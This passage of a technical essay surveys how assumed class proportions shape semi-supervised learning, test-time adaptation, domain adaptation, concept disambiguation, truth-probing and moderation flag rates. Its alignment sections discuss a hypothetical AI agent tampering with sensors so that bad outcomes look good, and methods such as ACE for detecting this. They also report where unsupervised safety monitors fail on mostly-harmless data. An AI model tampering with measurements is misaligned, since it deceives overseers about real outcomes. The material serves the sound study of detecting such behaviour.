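Mann and McCallum tested the method on five datasets of 40,000 to 200,000 cases, using the true class shares as the target. On three language tasks, including finding names in news text, it beat the alternatives at every amount of labelled data. On a fourth dataset, which contained messages about cars and aviation, a simple classifier trained with EM did better. They describe the method as surprisingly robust to errors in the assumed shares.

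The designer can also set a target for only some of the cases. For example, the target might be that half of the capitalized words in news text are names. Such targets can also steer a model towards one concept over another. Some chat assistants are trained with a related constraint on average cost.

### Correcting the labels before training on them

*Posterior Regularization for Structured Latent Variable Models* (Ganchev, Graça and colleagues, 2010) introduced *posterior regularization*, which requires the probabilities of the hidden labels to meet the constraint on average. One way to do this is to find the probabilities that meet the constraint while staying as close as possible to the model's own, then train the model towards them.

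With two classes and a fixed average, prior matching again gives the closest set of probabilities. In case B, the 10% target correctly moves a message from 0.50 to 0.73. In case A, the 10% target is outdated and moves a message from 0.50 to 0.65, although its true probability of harm is now 0.16. Further training then builds that mistake into the model's parameters.

*Distribution alignment* applies a similar correction to pseudo-labels. ReMixMatch, a 2020 method for training on labelled and unlabelled images, keeps a moving average of the model's recent predictions. It multiplies each class's predicted probability by the class's target share divided by its average, then rescales the results to add up to one. In case B, this single rescaling would move the message at 0.50 to 0.65, which is only part of the correction that prior matching makes.

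ReMixMatch uses the class distribution of the labelled data as its target. This is sensible if the labelled cases are a random sample of all cases, but moderation teams often label suspicious messages first. A target taken from those labels would far overstate the share of harmful messages.

The moving average is there because the true shares in a small batch vary by chance, so forcing each batch to match even a correct target would create false labels.

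### How a model collapses

A model trained on its own predictions can amplify its own errors. In the two-curve example, 10% of messages are harmful, but the classifier with the fewest errors flags only 6.2%. Suppose the system treats those flags as true labels, takes 6.2% as the new base rate, and adjusts its probabilities to match. It then flags 4.4% of the same messages. Over the next two rounds, the share flagged falls to 3.5% and then 2.9%. It eventually settles at about 1.2%, where the system catches only about 12% of harmful messages.

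A marginal constraint of 10% on the pseudo-labels breaks this loop, because a shortfall in one round can't lower the target for the next. The EM algorithm avoids it by averaging calibrated probabilities instead of counting flags.

Training a neural network changes its features and class boundaries, so more than the base rate can drift. *Entropy minimization*, a popular technique, rewards the model for confident predictions on unlabelled data. Mann and McCallum (2010) note in *Generalized Expectation Criteria for Semi-Supervised Learning with Weakly Labeled Data* that a model can satisfy this objective by giving every input the same label. Constraining the average prediction to match the assumed class shares prevents this. The constraint has to apply to the average because a model that matched the class shares on every input would assign every input to the largest class.

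### Adapting to a skewed stream

The danger is greatest in *test-time adaptation*, where a model keeps learning from unlabelled cases during use, without access to its original training data. Amar and Lindenbaum (2026) tested a marginal constraint as a safeguard in *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation*. In their basic system, one copy of an image classifier, the teacher, supplies pseudo-labels, and a second copy, the student, learns to give the same answers for altered versions of the images. The teacher's parameters are a moving average of the student's.

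The SCALAR method stores the teacher's predictions for the latest 1,024 images in a table with one row per image and one column per class. It rescales the rows so that each image's probabilities add up to one, then the columns so that each class's total meets its target. Each rescaling disturbs the other, so the method repeats both five times. The student then learns from the corrected rows for the newest images, with equal weight on these labels and the original objective. On the hardware tested, this added 10 megabytes of memory and no measurable time.

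Amar and Lindenbaum ran the system on ImageNet-C, a set of deliberately corrupted photographs in 1,000 classes. The images arrived in 15 segments, one for each type of corruption, such as noise or blur. In each segment, 50 classes had 100 images each and the other 950 had one each, and the 50 common classes changed from segment to segment. The researchers compared no constraint, a uniform target, and a target equal to the true shares in the segment. They also varied the speed of adaptation, mainly through the size of the training steps. The table gives average error rates over three runs:

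| Speed of adaptation | No constraint | Uniform target | True shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 86.8% | 48.1% | 46.1% |
| Medium | 48.3% | 42.9% | 42.5% |
| Low | 47.5% | 49.1% | 48.2% |

The unconstrained system collapsed in two of the three runs at high speed, and even a badly wrong target prevented this. The system was already stable at low speed, where the uniform target raised the error rate by 1.6 points. The true shares beat the uniform target at every speed. They did no better than leaving the system unconstrained at low speed, though the difference between those two was within the variation between runs.

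The drop from 86.8% to 48.1% overstates the practical benefit, because an operator could have reached 47.5% without any constraint by adapting more slowly. A fairer comparison is between the best unconstrained result, 47.5%, and the best result with the uniform target, 42.9%. The constraint made it safe to adapt at medium speed, which lowered the best result by 4.6 points.

If the system's final labels had matched the uniform target, at least 79% of them would have been wrong, because the 50 common classes made up 84% of the images and would have received only 5% of the labels. The actual error rate was far lower because SCALAR constrains only part of the training signal, not the final labels. A wrong rate is therefore much less harmful as a partial training target than as a quota on decisions.

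SCALAR also sharpens the teacher's predictions before balancing them. To check that sharpening was not responsible for the result, Amar and Lindenbaum tried sharpening without balancing, and the system again collapsed in two of three runs.

A wrong target can do more harm over time. In another experiment, only 50 of the 1,000 classes appeared, and the system went through the images five times. The researchers added SCALAR to EATA, an existing method that adapts only to images it selects as reliable and varied. With cautious settings, EATA alone reduced its error rate from 51.2% in the first pass to 44.2% in the fifth. With the uniform target, the error rate fell only from 51.6% to 48.7%, because matching that target meant continuing to assign images to absent classes. With the true shares, it fell to 42.6%.

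With aggressive settings, EATA collapsed in one of two runs. The uniform target prevented this but also kept the model from specializing in the classes that were present. With that target, the error rate rose slightly between the first and last passes, from 50.0% to 52.9%. When the target was the true class shares, it fell from 54.6% to 37.3%.

An operator who wants to switch the constraint on only when a collapse begins cannot reliably detect one from the *effective number of classes*, which Amar and Lindenbaum track. This measure is e raised to the entropy of the average prediction. It is 1,000 when the model uses all classes equally and falls as its predictions concentrate on fewer. But perfect predictions on the skewed segments would give only about 124, so a fall, like a falling flag rate, can mean either that the model is collapsing or that it is recognizing a real imbalance.

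Another safeguard changes which cases the model learns from without changing their labels. *GoTTA be Diverse* (Alhuwaider, Alsaedy et al., 2026) compares methods that store a small selection of recent images and adapt only to those. Some of these methods reserve equal space for each predicted class, so a long run of one class can't fill the memory. The researchers found that equal class shares were not enough, because the images stored for a class may be near-duplicates. Their own methods also favour variety within each class, which helped most when the memory was small and similar images arrived together. Class balancing still relies on pseudo-labels, so it can't restore a class that the model no longer predicts.

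### Assumed shares in the training data

An operator correcting for a change in class shares may also have to assume what the shares were in the training data. *Order-Aware Test-Time Adaptation* (Kim, Schlesinger and colleagues, 2026) uses the order of cases to improve predictions. In a stream of activity data, for example, someone who is sitting is unlikely to be running a moment later. The method learns such transitions from the model's recent predictions and uses them as a prior for the next case. Before applying this prior, it divides the model's probability for each class by that class's assumed share of the training data, to remove the model's old prior.

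The method assumes equal shares by default, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. To test this assumption, Kim and colleagues trained an image classifier on ten classes after removing 90% of the images in five of them. They then compared the default with the true training shares on two kinds of streams, each with two patterns of transitions. With the simpler pattern, the results were:

| | No correction | True training shares | Equal shares |
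|---|---|---|---|
| Classes now about equally common | 62.3% | 64.9% | 63.5% |
| Classes still unbalanced | 73.6% | 74.5% | 75.3% |

The figures are accuracies, and the results came in the same order under the other pattern. Using the true training shares worked better than wrongly assuming equal shares when the class distribution had changed, but worse when it had not.

The second result is odd in theory, because dividing out the true shares should be right in both cases as long as the new prior supplies the current ones. The prior learned from recent predictions probably captured only part of the imbalance, so the division removed information that the method did not fully replace. The differences are at most 1.4 points and come from a single small experiment, but they illustrate that using the correct old base rate can still make results worse without a good estimate of the new one.

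Kim and colleagues also learn the transitions from the model's raw predictions rather than the corrected ones, so that errors in the corrections don't reinforce themselves. This doesn't help if the raw predictions are too poor. In tests on 15 types of image corruption, the method tended to lower accuracy when the original model was right less than about 48% of the time.

### When two datasets are made to look alike

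Some training methods impose a marginal constraint without anyone choosing a rate. Suppose a team has labelled messages from one country and only unlabelled messages from another. A common approach is to train a model to turn messages into internal features that look the same for both countries. A second network, the discriminator, is trained to predict each message's country from its features, while the model is trained to make that impossible. A classifier trained on the first country's labels then uses these features for both countries.

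If the features have the same distribution in both countries, the classifier must flag the same share of messages in each. If 10% of messages are harmful in the first country and 2% in the second, the error floor implies that the two error rates add up to at least 8%. A classifier that makes no mistakes in the first country therefore gets at least 8% of messages wrong in the second.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, prove a bound that also covers features that match only approximately. They use the *Jensen–Shannon distance*, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Write d(labels) for the distance between the true label distributions of the two datasets and d(features) for the distance between their feature distributions. If d(labels) is at least as large as d(features),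 then

error in first + error in second ≥ ½ (d(labels) − d(features))²

The proof uses the triangle inequality. The distance between the true label distributions of the two datasets is at most the sum of three distances: between the true and predicted label distributions in the first dataset, between the predicted label distributions of the two datasets, and between the predicted and true label distributions in the second dataset.

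The middle leg is at most d(features), because the classifier computes its predictions from the features, and processing data can't make two distributions easier to tell apart. Each outer leg is at most the square root of the error rate in its dataset, because predictions that are nearly always right have nearly the same distribution as the labels. The two square roots therefore add up to at least d(labels) − d(features). Squaring gives the bound, because the square of a sum of two numbers is at most twice the sum of their squares.

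The bound is loose. For base rates of 10% and 2% and perfectly matched features, it gives a minimum total error of only 1.1%, compared with 8% from simple counting. It is useful because it applies at every degree of matching. When the label distributions differ, closer matching raises the minimum error.

Equal base rates don't make the approach safe either. In an example by Zhao and colleagues, the inputs in the first dataset are spread evenly between −1 and 0 and are positive above −½. Those in the second are spread evenly between 1 and 2 and are positive below 1½. Half of each dataset is positive, and a rule that labels everything between −½ and 1½ as positive classifies both correctly. Shifting the first dataset up by 1 and the second down by 1 makes their input distributions identical, with both spread evenly between 0 and 1. But the positive cases are now in the upper half of one dataset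 and the lower half of the other, so any rule that is right in one is wrong in the other.

The researchers also trained such a system on three collections of handwritten or photographed digits with different class shares. Accuracy on the unlabelled collection rose within the first ten rounds of training and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the labelled one kept improving. The decline fits the theory but doesn't by itself prove that the class shares caused it.

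### Reweighting before matching

The problem comes from matching all the features together. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proposes matching them within each class instead. Harmful messages should have the same distribution of features in both countries, and so should innocent ones, but the proportion of harmful messages may differ. The paper calls this condition *generalized label shift*. It is prior shift applied to the model's features, so the messages themselves can differ between the countries, for example in their slang.

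The team has no labels from the second country, so it can't match the classes directly. But it can weight each labelled message from the first country by its class's base rate in the second country divided by the same class's base rate in the first. This is the same ratio that corrects a model's probabilities after prior shift. The weighted messages then have the second country's class shares, so the model can match their features to those of the second country's messages without forcing equal flag rates in the two countries.

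The weights depend on the second country's unknown base rate, so the researchers estimate them during training with a version of Black Box Shift Estimation that rules out negative shares. After each pass through the data, they average the new estimate with the previous weights.

If generalized label shift holds, the error rates before and after the shift add up to at most twice the error rate of the worst class in the labelled data. This bound can be loose when a rare class is hard to recognize. In the two-curve example, the original threshold misses 39% of harmful messages, so the bound is 78%, but the actual error rates in case A add up to only about 13%.

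Reweighting improved the standard matching method on each of 100 digit-recognition tasks with varying class shares, by an average of 6.6 points. The gains tended to be larger when the class shares differed more. On a set of photographs of office and household objects, the researchers removed 70% of the labelled images in half the classes to create a large difference in class shares. Accuracy was 51.3% without any adaptation, 51.8% with standard matching, 57.6% with reweighting using estimated weights, and 60.9% with reweighting using the true weights.

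These are the best accuracies reached at any point in training, and finding that point requires labels from the second dataset. Reporting them favours standard matching, because its accuracy fell during training on the digits. In another test on the digits, the gain came mainly from the matching step. Using the true weights in that step alone raised accuracy from 83.2% to 94.4%, while reweighting only the classifier's training raised it to 84.5%.

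Estimating the weights can also preserve an error in them. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that if the model makes no errors on the labelled data and its features match perfectly under some set of weights, the estimation procedure returns those weights, even if they are wrong. A flexible model may distort its features to fit a false base rate, and the estimate will then match that rate. In their experiments, however, the weights moved towards the true values without quite reaching them. A team that suspects this problem can label a small random sample from the second country and compare its class shares with those the weights imply.

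## Using assumed proportions to select the intended concept

The methods so far assume that the meaning of the labels is known and address only how often each label applies. But training data can also leave the meaning open. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of training photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier could fit these labels perfectly by recognizing either the animals or the backgrounds. The two kinds of classifier disagree only on photographs that break the pattern, such as one of a cow in the desert. Data that fit several concepts equally well are *underspecified*, and ordinary training tends to select the most salient concept.

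In one set of chest X-rays, many images of patients with a collapsed lung also show the thin drain that doctors insert to treat it. A model trained on these images can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung, and then miss patients who haven't been treated yet.

The same ambiguity matters in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their designers intend. Suppose developers train a model to judge whether an AI agent's actions turned out well, and use sensor readings as labels. If every reading in the training data is accurate, "the outcome was good" and "the readings look good" fit the labels equally well. But if an agent later tampers with the sensors, the readings can look good when the outcome is bad.

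Unlabelled data from the new setting don't reveal which concept is right, but an assumption about their proportions can narrow the choice.

### What a proportion can tell apart

Suppose someone collects 1,000 new photographs, with these contents:

| | Grass | Sand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | 400 | 150 | 550 |
| Camel | 50 | 400 | 450 |
| Total | 450 | 550 | 1,000 |

Out of 1,000 images, the animal classifier labels 550 as cows and the background classifier labels 450, so an assumed rate of 55% favours the animal classifier. But if there were 100 cows on sand and 100 camels on grass, each classifier would label 500 images as cows, and no assumed share of cows could distinguish them. The gap between the two output rates is the share of images showing cows on sand minus the share showing camels on grass. A marginal constraint therefore helps only if one of these two kinds of image is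 more common than the other.

Another useful proportion is the *mix rate*, the share of new cases on which the two concepts disagree. It is 20% in both versions of the example. The mix rate can help in training two classifiers, one for each concept, that fit all the training labels and disagree on about a fifth of the new photographs. It doesn't indicate which concept is right, but a person can then choose between the two by labelling a few of the disputed photographs.

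A wrong mix rate forces errors, just as a wrong base rate does. If the classifiers must disagree on a share m of cases and the concepts disagree on a share r, then on at least |m − r| of the cases at least one classifier is wrong, because two correct classifiers would disagree exactly where the concepts do.

### Half of every batch

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, assumed the simplest possible proportion. They studied a small language model supervising a large one as an analogy for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The small model learned a task from true labels and then labelled new examples. A larger model from the GPT-4 family learned from those labels, including the mistaken ones. A model could learn at least two concepts from such labels: the correct answer and the answer that the small model would give.

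To steer the large model towards the correct answer, the researchers trained it partly on its own predictions. The target for each example was

target = (1 − α) × small model's probability + α × large model's own hard label

The hard label was 1 if the large model's probability was above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The researchers reset the threshold for each batch so that exactly half the examples got a 1. The weight α started at 0 and rose to 0.75 for the largest models and 0.5 for the others.

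Burns and colleagues measured success by how much of the gap this method closed between the performance of the small model and that of a large model trained on true labels. On 22 language tasks, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. Little of that gain seems to come from the half-positive threshold. They report that the threshold had a small or neutral effect for most datasets and pairs of models, though it significantly improved results in a few settings.

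The threshold may have been mostly neutral because the researchers had balanced the classes, dropping examples whenever one class exceeded 55%. If the small model also gave each label about half the time, its answers had about the same proportions as the correct ones, so the threshold could not distinguish between the two sets of answers. The threshold could still keep the large model's labels from collapsing into one class, as other marginal constraints on pseudo-labels do.

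Theory supports using confident predictions, but it isn't evidence for or against the 50% figure. The analysis in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a student model is more likely to outperform its teacher when the student's predictions have low entropy.

Requiring exactly half of each batch to be labeled positive causes errors even on balanced data. Burns and colleagues used batches of 32 for the language tasks, and the number of positive examples in a random batch differs from 16 by about 2.2 on average. The threshold would therefore give even a perfect student the wrong hard label on 7% of examples. If only 10% of examples were positive, it would give the wrong label on 40%. With α at 0.75, an innocent message that the small model rates at 0.1 would then get a target of 0.775 if it fell in the upper half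 of its batch.

The researchers were aware of this. They write that the choice of half reflects the class shares, and that with unbalanced data the share should come from the small model's predictions. However, such an estimate inherits the small model's bias, as the classify-and-count method does. The researchers also report negative results with confidence losses when the training data were highly unbalanced or when they left out the rebalancing step.

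### Training two classifiers to differ

The method that Lee and colleagues propose, DivDis, looks for both concepts at once. It trains one network with two outputs, called heads. Both heads learn the labelled data, and two further terms apply to their predictions on unlabelled data from the new setting:

loss = error on labelled data + λ₁ × mutual information between the heads + λ₂ × each head's departure from an assumed label distribution

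*Mutual information* measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's, and is zero when the answers are statistically independent. Lee and colleagues chose independence over maximum disagreement because a head that always gives the opposite answer still relies on the same feature.

Mutual information is also zero if one head gives every new photograph the same label. The last term discourages this. Like Mann and McCallum's penalty, it pulls the head's average prediction towards an assumed distribution, which designers usually copy from the labelled data.

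The two terms together imply a mix rate that the designer never states. If each head labels a share q of the photographs as cows and their answers are independent, the heads disagree on a share 2q(1 − q). That is 50% when q is 50%, and 18% when q is 10%.

After training, a person labels a few of the cases where the heads differ most (16 in most experiments) and keeps the head that gets more of them right. The assumed proportions help produce the candidate heads, and the labels determine which one is kept.

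Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on Waterbirds, a set of images of landbirds and waterbirds on land or water backgrounds. In their harder version, every labelled bird appears on its usual background. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, was 7.0% with ordinary training and 82.4% with DivDis. It was still 77.5% when they removed the penalty on the label distribution, so most of the improvement came from making the heads independent. On three other datasets, adding the penalty changed worst-group accuracy by between −0.8 and +3.9 points, which is within the variation between runs.

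*D-BAT*, the method of *Agree to Disagree* (2022), demands more disagreement. It starts with a model trained in the ordinary way, then trains a second model to fit the labelled data and to disagree with the first on unlabelled cases. The penalty for each unlabelled case is

−ln(probability that the two models give different labels)

The penalty is 3.9 if both models give the same label a probability of 99%, and 0.02 if they are equally confident in opposite labels. D-BAT therefore pushes the models to disagree on every case, which amounts to assuming a mix rate of 100%.

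*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when these implied rates are wrong. In its theoretical example, points lie in a square, the correct label depends on horizontal position, and a misleading concept depends on vertical position. The first classifier has learned the misleading concept. The paper proves that D-BAT's second classifier is correct if the two concepts disagree on all the unlabelled points, and that the second classifier in a version of DivDis that trains its classifiers one after the other is correct if the concepts disagree on half of them.

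At other mix rates, the second classifier learns a distorted version of the concept. If the concepts disagree on 75% of the unlabelled points, DivDis must turn a third of these disagreements into agreements to reduce the rate to 50%. The second classifier's boundary is then 34 degrees off, and it mislabels a sixth of all points in the square. With D-BAT and a mix rate of 50%, the second classifier becomes the exact opposite of the first and gets even the labelled examples wrong.

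The researchers found the same pattern in artificial images that join a handwritten digit to a picture of a car or truck. Accuracy fell by up to 30 points away from each method's best mix rate, and neither a different penalty strength nor more classifiers made up the loss. The effect was much smaller on CelebA, a large collection of photographs of celebrities, where the correct concept was hair colour and the misleading one was gender:

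| Mix rate in the unlabelled data | D-BAT | Sequential DivDis |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| 50% | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| 0% | 74.6% | 73.2% |

Using the wrong one of the first two rates lowered accuracy by less than two points. The large drop came when the unlabelled photographs contained no disagreements, because any such method then has nothing to learn from.

Sometimes researchers can arrange the proportion instead of assuming it. For the X-rays, Lee and colleagues selected unlabelled images so that half showed a drain. They measured performance by *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. When the positive cases were patients without a drain, AUROC rose from 0.717 to 0.737. Benoit and colleagues also suggest collecting unlabelled data with a suitable mix rate. But arranging the proportion requires knowing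 what the misleading feature is, and often nobody knows.

### A lower bound on disagreement

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, replace the exact mix rate with a minimum. Their method, ACE, also trains two heads on the labelled data. For each unlabelled image, it calculates the probability that the first head's label is 0 and the second's is 1, and the probability of the reverse. It then selects the images with the highest probability of each kind of disagreement and trains the heads to disagree more confidently on them. The loss on the unlabelled data is

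average of [−ln p₁(0) − ln p₂(1)] over the top k₀₁ images + average of [−ln p₁(1) − ln p₂(0)] over the top k₁₀ images

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two heads' probabilities, and the assumed lower bound determines k₀₁ and k₁₀. By default, a bound of 10% means selecting 5% of the images for each kind of disagreement. The loss excludes the other images, so the heads may agree or disagree on them. During training, the bound rises gradually from zero to its final value.

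Daniels and colleagues prove when the correct pair of concepts minimizes each method's loss on unlabelled data:

| Method | Condition |
|---|---|
| D-BAT | The concepts disagree on every case |
| DivDis | The concepts are statistically independent |
| ACE | Each kind of disagreement is at least as common as its assumed lower bound |

ACE's loss can't be negative. A correct and fully confident pair of heads ranks the real disagreements first, so if there are enough of them, every selected image is a real disagreement and the loss is zero. If there are too few, the selection includes an image to which the correct pair gives other labels, and the loss is positive.

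The proof for DivDis covers only the mutual information. With the penalty included, both concepts must also match the assumed label distribution. In the Waterbirds target data, about 79% of the images show landbirds but only 50% have land backgrounds, so no single distribution fits both heads. This mismatch may help select the intended concept, because a distribution copied from the labelled data, where the larger class makes up about 77%, fits the birds much better than the backgrounds.

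Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee that training finds the right pair. With a bound of zero, ACE always meets the condition but is just ordinary training. With a low bound, many wrong pairs also reach zero loss, because they need to disagree on only a few images. Daniels and colleagues warn that the heads may learn to disagree based on an unrelated feature.

The proof also treats the unlabelled data as a whole, while training selects images from one batch at a time. With batches of 64 and a bound of 10%, ACE selects three images for each kind of disagreement. If the true mix rate is exactly 10%, split evenly, about 37% of batches contain fewer than three images of a given kind, so ACE has to select at least one wrong image. If the true rate is 20%, this happens in only 4% of batches. It is therefore safer to set the bound somewhat below the true rate than equal to it.

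### Tests at different mix rates

Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six datasets in which two concepts fit the labelled data perfectly, and varied the mix rate of the unlabelled data from 10% to 100%. They judged how well the two heads captured both concepts. ACE with a bound of 10% did best at a mix rate of 10%, but got worse as the mix rate rose. With a bound of 50%, it did best at mix rates of 50% and above, and did poorly below that. DivDis worked best at 50% and D-BAT at 100%, in line with the proofs.

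They also tested the methods on the original Waterbirds data, in which some labelled birds appear on the unusual background. The figures are accuracies over three measures:

| Method | Birds | Backgrounds | Birds, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| ACE, bound of 10% | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
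| ACE, bound of 50% | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

The concepts disagree on about half of the target images, so the 50% bound was almost exactly right. The 10% bound was also true, but it was too low to help much. Worst-group accuracy was only 2.8 points higher than with ordinary training, and results varied by more than 10 points between runs. Conditions also favoured DivDis, since birds and backgrounds are nearly independent in these images. Its worst-group accuracy was close to that of ACE with the 50% bound, and the two methods differed mainly in how well they recognized backgrounds.

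An operator may be able to estimate a suitable bound from unlabelled data. In theory, ACE's loss on held-out data stays roughly constant as the bound rises to the true mix rate, then increases. Daniels and colleagues trained ACE with many bounds and looked for this increase. The signal was very strong on artificial images and moderately strong on real ones. However, they knew the true mix rates and test results when they chose the cut-off for an acceptable loss, so they have not shown that an operator could choose it without labels.

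### Detecting false measurements

An assumed proportion is more useful in sensor tampering because the measurements and the real outcome disagree in only one direction. An agent has a reason to make a bad outcome look good, but no reason to tamper when the outcome is good. Daniels and colleagues therefore trained ACE only on cases where the measurements looked good but the outcome might be bad. This also identifies which head represents the real outcome without extra labels.

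The researchers used two datasets, *Diamond in a Vault* and *Generated Stories*, with language models of 350 million and 1 billion parameters. The measurements in the labelled data were reliable. In the unlabelled data, about 10% of cases were false positives, in which the measurements looked good but the outcome was bad. The researchers set ACE's bound to 10% and tested how well ACE separated real positives from false ones.

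The best method on both datasets was a probe that looks for evidence of tampering, with an AUROC of 0.985 on *Diamond in a Vault* and 0.961 on *Generated Stories*. ACE came within 0.01 of the probe on the first dataset. On the second, ACE did worse than the probe but clearly better than DivDis and two simpler methods. The probe learns from untrusted cases in which the measurements contradict each other, so it depends on agents sometimes leaving traces of failed tampering. ACE didn't use the untrusted measurements, so it could be useful against an agent that never leaves such traces.

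In this test the assumed rate was about right. Outside a benchmark, an operator would want to find out the rate of tampering more than almost anything else. If tampering occurred in only 2% of cases, a lower bound of 10% would train the heads on wrong labels for another 8% of cases. If it never occurred, any lower bound above zero would be false.

### An exact rate or a minimum

Lee and colleagues report that DivDis is not very sensitive to its assumed label distribution, while Daniels and colleagues list sensitivity to the lower bound as one of ACE's two main limitations. These findings concern different assumptions, so they don't show that DivDis is more robust. Lee and colleagues varied the assumed share of each class, whereas ACE's bound is on how often the concepts disagree. When Daniels and colleagues varied the true mix rate, DivDis was sensitive to it as well.

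The evidence that DivDis is insensitive to the assumed distribution q is also narrow. It comes from the Waterbirds benchmark, where an assumed share of 0.1 still gave a worst-group accuracy close to 80%. In the original labelled set, 240 images (about 5%) show a bird on the unusual background, so the labels already favour the correct concept. If the 0.1 referred to waterbirds, it was only about 11 points below their 21% share of the target data. The loss also includes q only as a soft penalty, which its other terms can outweigh. The result suggests that a moderate error in q does little harm when the labels carry some information about the right concept, but it does not show what a large error would do when they carry none.

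A minimum mix rate is safer than an exact one if the operator sets it low enough. If the true rate is r, an exact rate of m forces errors on at least |m − r| of cases. A minimum forces errors only if it is above the true rate. Suppose an operator correctly believes that the mix rate is between 10% and 50%. Fixing it at 30% could force errors on up to 20% of cases, while a minimum of 10% would force none.

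The 10% minimum is safer but provides a weaker training signal. If the true rate were 50%, it might accomplish little, as it did on Waterbirds. A 50% minimum would work best in that case, but if the true rate were 10%, it would force errors on 40% of cases, more than requiring exactly 30% would.

### When most statements are true

A constraint can also depend on class proportions when its designer never specifies any. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced *contrast-consistent search*, or CCS, which looks for a representation of truth inside a language model without using labels. For each yes-or-no question, the researchers feed the model two statements, one with the answer "Yes" and one with "No", and record its internal activations. They then train a probe, a simple function that turns each set of activations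 into a probability of truth, to minimize

(p(yes) − (1 − p(no)))² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term rules out the useless solution of assigning both statements a probability of 0.5.

The most obvious difference between the two statements is the last word. To stop the probe from learning that difference, the researchers subtract the average activation of all "Yes" statements from the activation of each one, and do the same for the "No" statements. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the next most salient feature may not be truth.

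This subtraction can also remove the truth signal. Suppose that truth moves the activations by +1 along some direction and falsehood by −1, and that "Yes" is correct for a share π of the questions. The average position of the "Yes" statements is then 2π − 1. With balanced data the average is zero, so the subtraction has no effect along this direction. If 99% of the "Yes" statements are true, the average is 0.98, so true statements end up at 0.02 and false ones at −1.98. The variance along this direction is 4π(1 − π), which here is 4% of its value in balanced data. If all the "Yes" statements are true, no variation remains along this direction, and the probe has to use some other feature.

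Burns and colleagues balanced the labels in all ten of their datasets, so their results don't test this problem. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the model directly gave 62.8%, which rose to 67.2% when the researchers moved the threshold so that half of the answers were "Yes". Both methods therefore benefited from the balance.

CCS separates statements into two groups without indicating which group is true, and Burns and colleagues scored it using whichever labeling gave the higher accuracy. Someone who knew that most statements were true could pick the larger group. A drawback of balanced data is that this method doesn't work when half the statements are true.

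In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of unbalanced training data. They trained probes on solutions to school mathematics problems, varied the share of correct solutions from 0% to 100%, and measured how well the probes ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones in a separate test set. CCS did much worse than with balanced data when all the training solutions were correct, as the calculation above predicts, but did as well or better when they were all incorrect.

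Canavan and colleagues call the second result surprising because the subtraction should remove truth in both cases. Correct solutions are all equally correct, but wrong solutions may differ in how obviously wrong they are, so some variation related to truth would survive the subtraction when the solutions are wrong.

This asymmetry is a problem for safety monitoring, where most available examples are harmless. The researchers also trained probes and prompts to separate safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from them without labels had an AUROC above 0.75. A probe trained only on labelled comparisons of numbers, such as whether one is larger than another, reached 0.87 with the larger of two Llama models. It wasn't trained on the commands, so their proportions could not affect it. With the smaller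 model, the probe reached only 0.67, while CCS with balanced data could reach 0.75.

Canavan and colleagues suggest a possible remedy: label the training examples roughly with a simple prompt, then resample them to make the classes more equal. They did not test it, and they note that it could fail if the model picks up on some feature other than truth. It also needs at least a few malicious examples to resample, so it would not work on an entirely safe set.

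## Flag rates in content moderation

When the number of reviewers determines a platform's flag rate, the platform is in effect using a quota. This is easy to overlook while traffic is steady, because a quota and a threshold flag about the same posts until traffic changes.

### From score to decision

YouTube works roughly like the two-threshold system Lykouris and Weng describe, with automatic removal above the upper threshold and human review between the two. According to YouTube's *Report March 2026* (2026), models find potentially violating videos, which moderators may then assess; the system can act without human review when confidence is high, for instance because a video resembles one YouTube has already removed. The moderators' decisions also help train the models.

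The upper threshold can stay where it is however many posts exceed it, because automatic removal costs very little per post. The lower threshold determines how many posts need a reviewer. When more posts need review than reviewers can read, the platform has to raise the lower threshold or let posts wait. Either way, reviewers read the same number of posts, so the lower threshold acts as a quota.

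Waiting is only a partial solution, because people can see a post while it is in the queue. *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (Facebook, 2019) lists review time as one of four reasons why people see harmful content, along with late detection, wrong decisions and failure to detect the content at all.

### A surge in numbers

A hypothetical platform receives 10,000 posts a day, of which 200 violate its rules. Its reviewers can read 300 posts a day, and on a normal day exactly 300 posts score between the two thresholds. The example assumes for now that reviewers always judge correctly.

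Then violations triple to 600. The 9,800 innocent posts stay the same, and each kind of post gets the same scores as before, so this is prior shift. The reviewers start with the highest-scoring posts and stop after 300.

| | Normal day | Surge |
|---|---|---|
| Violating posts | 200 | 600 |
| Removed automatically | 57 violating, 3 innocent | 171 violating, 3 innocent |
| Between the thresholds | 100 violating, 200 innocent | 300 violating, 200 innocent |
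| Read by reviewers | 100 violating, 200 innocent | 210 violating, 90 innocent |
| Violating posts left up | 43 | 219 |
| Recall | 78.5% | 63.5% |

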